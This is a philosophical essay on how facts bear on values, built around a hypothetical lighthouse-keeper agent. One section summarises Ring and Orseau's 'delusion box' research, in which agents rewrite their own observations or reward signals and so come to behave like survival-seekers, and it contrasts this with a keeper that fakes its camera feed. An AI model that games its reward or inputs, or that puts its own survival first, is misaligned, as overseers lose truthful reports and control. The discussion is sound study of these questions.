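A goal can be possible and still do too much psychological harm to the people who pursue it. Rietti (2009), in *Utilitarianism and Psychological Realism*, distinguishes Flanagan's appeal to what people can do from arguments about this kind of harm, such as those of the philosopher Michael Stocker. For example, people might be able to treat every friendship as a means to the general good, but they would probably lose most of their friends.

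A central claim of John Dewey's *Theory of Valuation* (1939) is that people cannot judge an end properly without considering the means it requires. Dewey illustrated this with a comic story by the essayist Charles Lamb, in which a house burns down with some pigs inside. The owners touch the pigs, lick their scorched fingers and discover the taste of roast pork. From then on, they burn down a house whenever they want some. Dewey thought this would be sensible if an end had its value in isolation and the means mattered only for reaching it, since the owners do get their pork.

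The missing premise is that the owners also care about having somewhere to live. Similarly, the keeper could light a beacon on the last 30 nights by burning the village's fishing boats. A light on every night would then be possible, so "ought implies can" would be no objection to it. But burning the boats would save only 0.3 more ships on average, and a keeper that cared about the fishermen would probably leave the boats alone.

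This seems to count against a plan but not against its end. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Evolutionary Values* treats it as a truism that means cannot determine ends. Roast pork tastes just as good to someone who has worked out what it costs, and the sensible response is to look for a cheaper way to cook it. In Estlund's example, we should not cut off thieves' hands even if this would end theft, but it does not follow that theft is permissible.

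Dewey would answer that people seldom have a finished end before they start looking for means. They have an "end-in-view", a provisional plan for dealing with some difficulty, and they revise it as they learn what it involves. A student who wants to be a doctor may want to do research instead after learning about the night shifts and paperwork. In *The Rationality of Facts and Values*, Edward Walter likewise argues that people should develop their ends as intelligently as their means, because they care about the consequences.

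This is a good account of people, whose many goals compete for the same time and money. It is less useful as a guide for an agent with only one final goal. The loss of a house would matter to a paperclip maximiser only if the house was useful for making paperclips.

### Values that rest on a mistake

Suppose the keeper reveres the lamp because it believes its predecessor died keeping the lamp lit, and then learns that the predecessor in fact retired. This discovery gives the keeper a reason to give up its reverence if it wanted to honour a real sacrifice. That want is the value premise, and without it the discovery would give the keeper no such reason.

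Walter thinks a great many attitudes depend on beliefs. If a white person is repelled by black people, he argues, the feeling comes from a belief that they are inferior or a fear of what equality would bring, and new information and training can change the attitude. In an example he takes from the philosopher C. L. Stevenson, two people argue about sex before marriage. One says that birth control has removed the original reason for the rule against it. The other replies that pregnancy is still possible and that dropping the rule could cause psychological harm. Walter says that if the second person runs out of reasons and appeals only to an attitude, that person has abandoned the rational method, because the rule began as a means to an end.

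This last step is doubtful. A rule may begin as a means and later become something that people value for its own sake. To someone who values chastity for its own sake, the availability of birth control is irrelevant. A false belief can also lead people to something that they go on to value without it. Someone who took up stargazing because of astrology may stop believing in astrology and still enjoy stargazing. The argument from error works against values whose holders regard the false belief as their reason for holding the value, and finding out whether they do usually requires asking them.

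A harder question is whether to correct an error that does some good. Flanagan holds that communities should not build solidarity on attractive beliefs that lack evidence, even if those beliefs hold people together efficiently. He writes that "Truth respect is basic" and that disrespect for truth reliably leads to personal and political dysfunction. This prediction may have exceptions. A village might be kinder because it wrongly believes that its founder was a saint. If so, the case for telling the villagers depends on whether truth is worth having for its own sake. But the villagers cannot easily believe the story for its benefits, because once they see that the benefits are their only reason, they have begun to doubt it.

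### Wanting the lamp lit and wanting to see it lit

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), the AI researchers Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau asked what ideally intelligent agents would do if they could alter their own observations. They imagined a "delusion box" between an agent and the world. The agent can program the box to change whatever comes in through its sensors. They compared four kinds of agent.

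| Agent | What it seeks | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The highest reward signal | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that show its goal achieved | Produces those observations |
| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of what it will observe | Makes its observations easy to predict |
| Knowledge-seeking | Information about its environment | Has no lasting use for it, since inputs it chose itself teach it little |

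Ring and Orseau also considered what happens if the environment can change the agent's code. An agent that has set its reward to the maximum has nothing left to gain, but it can still lose the reward if something damages its code. They concluded that, under reasonable assumptions, such an agent would behave exactly like one whose only task was to survive. Even a completely deluded agent would therefore have to keep track of real threats to itself.

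A mechanical keeper that watches the lamp through a camera could face the same temptation. If its utility depends on the picture, it can raise that utility by taping a photograph of a lit lamp over the lens, much as the diamond machine could hold up a picture of a diamond. A keeper whose utility depends on the lamp itself will predict that the photograph would leave the lamp dark, and reject the idea. It also has a reason to keep its camera clean and to distrust anyone who offers to adjust the camera, because it needs accurate information to look after the lamp.

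Contact with reality is therefore very useful to an agent that values something outside its own experience. The argument depends on the premise that the agent does value such a thing, or ought to. The keeper with the photograph may know that the lamp is out, be mistaken about nothing else, and still be content with the picture.

Most people do not seem to be like that keeper. *What are Emotions?* describes conversations in which people are asked what they ultimately want. They often name something like money or status, then explain that it would make them feel happy or accomplished. When asked whether they just want the feeling, they say no and give up on the conversation. They may only be tired of being questioned, but their answer suggests that they also care about the thing itself. Robert Nozick got a similar response in 1974, when he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences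 they liked. Many readers thought they would refuse to plug in for life, because they wanted to do things and not just have the experience of doing them. These responses are good evidence about what people value, but they do not show that an agent without such values is making an error.

### Survival

Any agent with a long-term goal has to survive long enough to achieve it. Some writers have hoped to draw more than this from facts about survival. In 1969 *Zygon*, an American journal of religion and science, published papers from a conference on the subject and later a set of replies. *On Human Values and Natural Science*, the journal's introduction to the replies, presents the original papers as a challenge to a reigning dogma in philosophy.

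Stephen Pepper (1969), in *Survival Value*, argued that values come from "selective systems", natural processes that sort acts into correct and incorrect ones. He later gave the example of his morning shower, where he turned the knob from slightly too cold to slightly too hot and then to the temperature that satisfied him. His body set the standard, and anyone could describe that standard. Pepper thought natural selection was another selective system, with survival as its standard. People's own purposes aim at satisfaction, which may conflict with survival in an emergency. He had nuclear war in mind, and feared that people who ignored what survival required would not last.

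May Leavenworth, in *On the Impotence of Unnatural Values*, used Pepper's idea to answer Hume. She accepted Hume's law but thought that some facts already contain values, such as the fact that a way of behaving helps people survive. If so, scientists could investigate which moral principles are best. She argued that anyone who still asked whether people ought to survive was imagining a self outside the chain of natural causes, and that the artificial values of such a self could achieve nothing.

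Wall objected in *The Specter of Hume* that survival does not help us choose between rival moral theories, because societies of utilitarians, Kantians and perhaps even egoists could all survive. He added that not everyone wants survival. A Hindu mystic who seeks release from rebirth may have little interest in it for himself or anyone else. In his later paper, Wall accused Leavenworth and Pepper of arguing in a circle. They held that facts about survival contain values because natural selection is a source of value, but seemed able to show this only by assuming that those facts contain values. Against the claim that unnatural values are powerless, he observed that egoists since Epicurus have not generally died early.

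Joseph Margolis, in *Facts and Values and Sciences of Value*, compared people with knives. A knife has a function, so we can say what makes a knife good, but nobody has shown that human beings have a function. Nearly everyone wants to stay alive, and those who act against this interest owe others an explanation. But people can rationally give up their lives for a cause. Margolis also complained that Pepper never explained how to settle a conflict between survival and satisfaction.

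Pepper's reply, *On a Descriptive Theory of Value*, argues that social pressure settles how strict a society's institutions should be. When they are too lax to keep the society secure, it generally centralises control, and when they are stricter than circumstances require, it loosens them. This may accurately describe what societies do. But a frightened society can adopt cruel rules that it did not need, and Pepper's theory would then describe the pressure without showing that the rules were justified.

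A decade later, Hefner (1980), a theologian writing in the same journal, noted in *Survival as a Human Value* that scientists still disagreed about *what* survives. Some spoke of individuals, and others of groups, genes, cultures or whole ecosystems. The answer affects how people should live. A keeper concerned only with its own survival, for instance, might do best to burn the oil in its stove. Hefner had also heard estimates that a species lasts 20 to 40 million years on average, which would make survival temporary. He thought survival tends to take over discussions of value because a threat to our existence seems to need fixing before we can attend to anything else. That is a reason to deal with the threat first, but it does not make survival the thing most worth having.

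In *Hume Was Right*, Elias Kunnas argues that we can learn from physics which values destroy the civilisations that hold them, but not what to value. He openly states the missing premise, that people choose to care whether their civilisation lasts. An engineer who predicts that a bridge will collapse has not said that anyone ought to keep it up, and in the same way, physical limits on civilisations matter only to people who make that choice.

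This is clearer than Leavenworth's position and seems right as far as it goes. But Kunnas then adopts a much larger premise, which he calls a wager, that the objective is to keep generating complexity. Given that objective, he thinks physics and game theory determine the virtues and leave little free choice. But people might want their civilisation to last so that they can pray, sing or bring up children, and have no interest in complexity. Even those who accept the objective may have many ways to pursue it, just as engineers who agree about gravity still build different bridges. Kunnas also writes that anyone who wants anything has to persist, which is too strong, because the keeper that gave up its place in the boat got what it wanted without surviving.

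### Something to reason from

People who value different things can still agree about how much oil is left. During the *Zygon* debate, Roy Wood Sellars wrote in *A Possible Integration of Science and Philosophy* that valuations must take account of facts, although he did not want to derive one from the other. Walter gave a practical reason for taking account of facts. People's interests affect one another, so they have the best chance of protecting their own if they settle disputes by reasoning.

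Suppose the villagers love to see the lamp shining over a calm sea, and stay indoors during storms. They want the keeper to use its oil on the 60 calm nights, but the keeper wants to light all 30 stormy ones. Each night of light moved from a stormy night to a calm one means 0.09 more ships lost on average. Both sides can accept this figure, whatever they care about, and can agree to reject any plan that leaves oil in the tank. They might settle on 20 stormy nights and 40 calm ones, knowing that the villagers' ten extra evenings will mean 0.9 more ships lost on average. The facts do not show whether ten evenings of light are worth that loss.

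Wall hoped that informed people might agree about fundamental values too. He proposed that a fundamental moral judgement is one that any reflective, logical and sufficiently informed person in a normal state of mind would accept. Leavenworth asked why these judges would need information if no fact could support a fundamental judgement. Wall replied that beliefs can *cause* people to change their fundamental norms without giving them logical grounds for doing so. He said that people with only true beliefs might all hold the same norms, but accepted that if they did not, there would be no way to choose between their norms.

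This argument depends on the value premise that agreement, or at least peace, is worth having. A keeper strong enough to ignore the village may not need either. Facts can also start disputes. The keeper and the villagers both wanted the lamp lit every night, and had nothing to argue about until they learned that the oil was short. If they had gone on believing there was enough, they would have stayed friendly for two months and then had the same dispute with no oil left.

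### Sour grapes

Anyone who tries to keep values within the facts risks forming what the Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster called adaptive preferences, wants that shrink to fit what is available without the person intending it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), he explained them with the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it cannot reach are sour. Similarly, a keeper that learns about the oil might come to feel that calm nights never needed a light.

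The damage appears when circumstances change. If a supply boat arrives in midwinter and offers enough oil for the other 30 nights at a low price, a keeper that still wants the lamp lit all winter will buy it and guide 0.3 more ships on average, while the keeper whose wants have shrunk will send the boat away. Adaptive preferences can also make a bad society look good, because if we judge a society only by how satisfied its members are, its rulers can improve the result by getting people to want less.

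Elster did not condemn every change of this kind. He contrasted the fox, which runs down what it can't have, with people who deliberately shape their own characters, as the Stoics advised. These people tend to find more to enjoy in what they do have. He also exempted people who change their minds because they have tried the alternatives.

Someone who defends feasibility can reply that the fox went further than the argument requires. The keeper had a reason to choose the best feasible plan, but no reason to think less of the infeasible ones. The fox also now believes something false about grapes, so it is a poor example of an agent that respects the facts.

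That reply does not cover every case. A girl whose society never let her attend school may grow up not wanting an education, without believing anything false about schools. A painter who loses his sight may come to care more about music. Both people's wants have adapted to their situations, but most of us would regret the first change and admire the second. We judge them differently because of what we think is good for each person, and whether someone else could and should have removed the limit.

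### Limits that were not there

Agents can be wrong about what is possible. The theologian Ralph Wendell Burhoe gave a paper in December 1968, three days after three astronauts returned from orbiting the moon. In it he mentioned old objections to reaching the East by sailing west, and the claim that it was preposterous to suppose a man could jump to the moon.

Wrongly thinking that something is impossible is an unusually hard mistake to correct, because people who make it have no reason to try. The opposite mistake can be discovered by trying and failing. A keeper that still wants 90 nights of light will at least ask the next island whether it has any oil to spare. This is a practical argument for keeping some values that seem out of reach, and it is strongest when asking takes little effort or oil. If the keeper had to use half its oil to get to the next island, it would need better evidence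 that the island had some.

*Ethics and Human Nature* suggests that some philosophers have resisted tying ethics to human nature because they feared it would justify oppression and discrimination. They had some reason to worry, since opponents of women's suffrage often argued that nature had made women unfit for politics. In *The Subjection of Women* (1869), John Stuart Mill replied that people usually call something "unnatural" when it is only uncustomary.

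Opponents like these often have their facts wrong, and better evidence is the remedy. Women who voted and held office, for example, soon showed what they could do. But Estlund offers an example in which evidence would not help. Some men cannot stand to be at a business meeting with a woman. Estlund doubts that this is part of male human nature, but supposes that it is. Anyone arranging a meeting for tomorrow would then have to take account of it, but keeping women out of positions of economic power would still be unjust.
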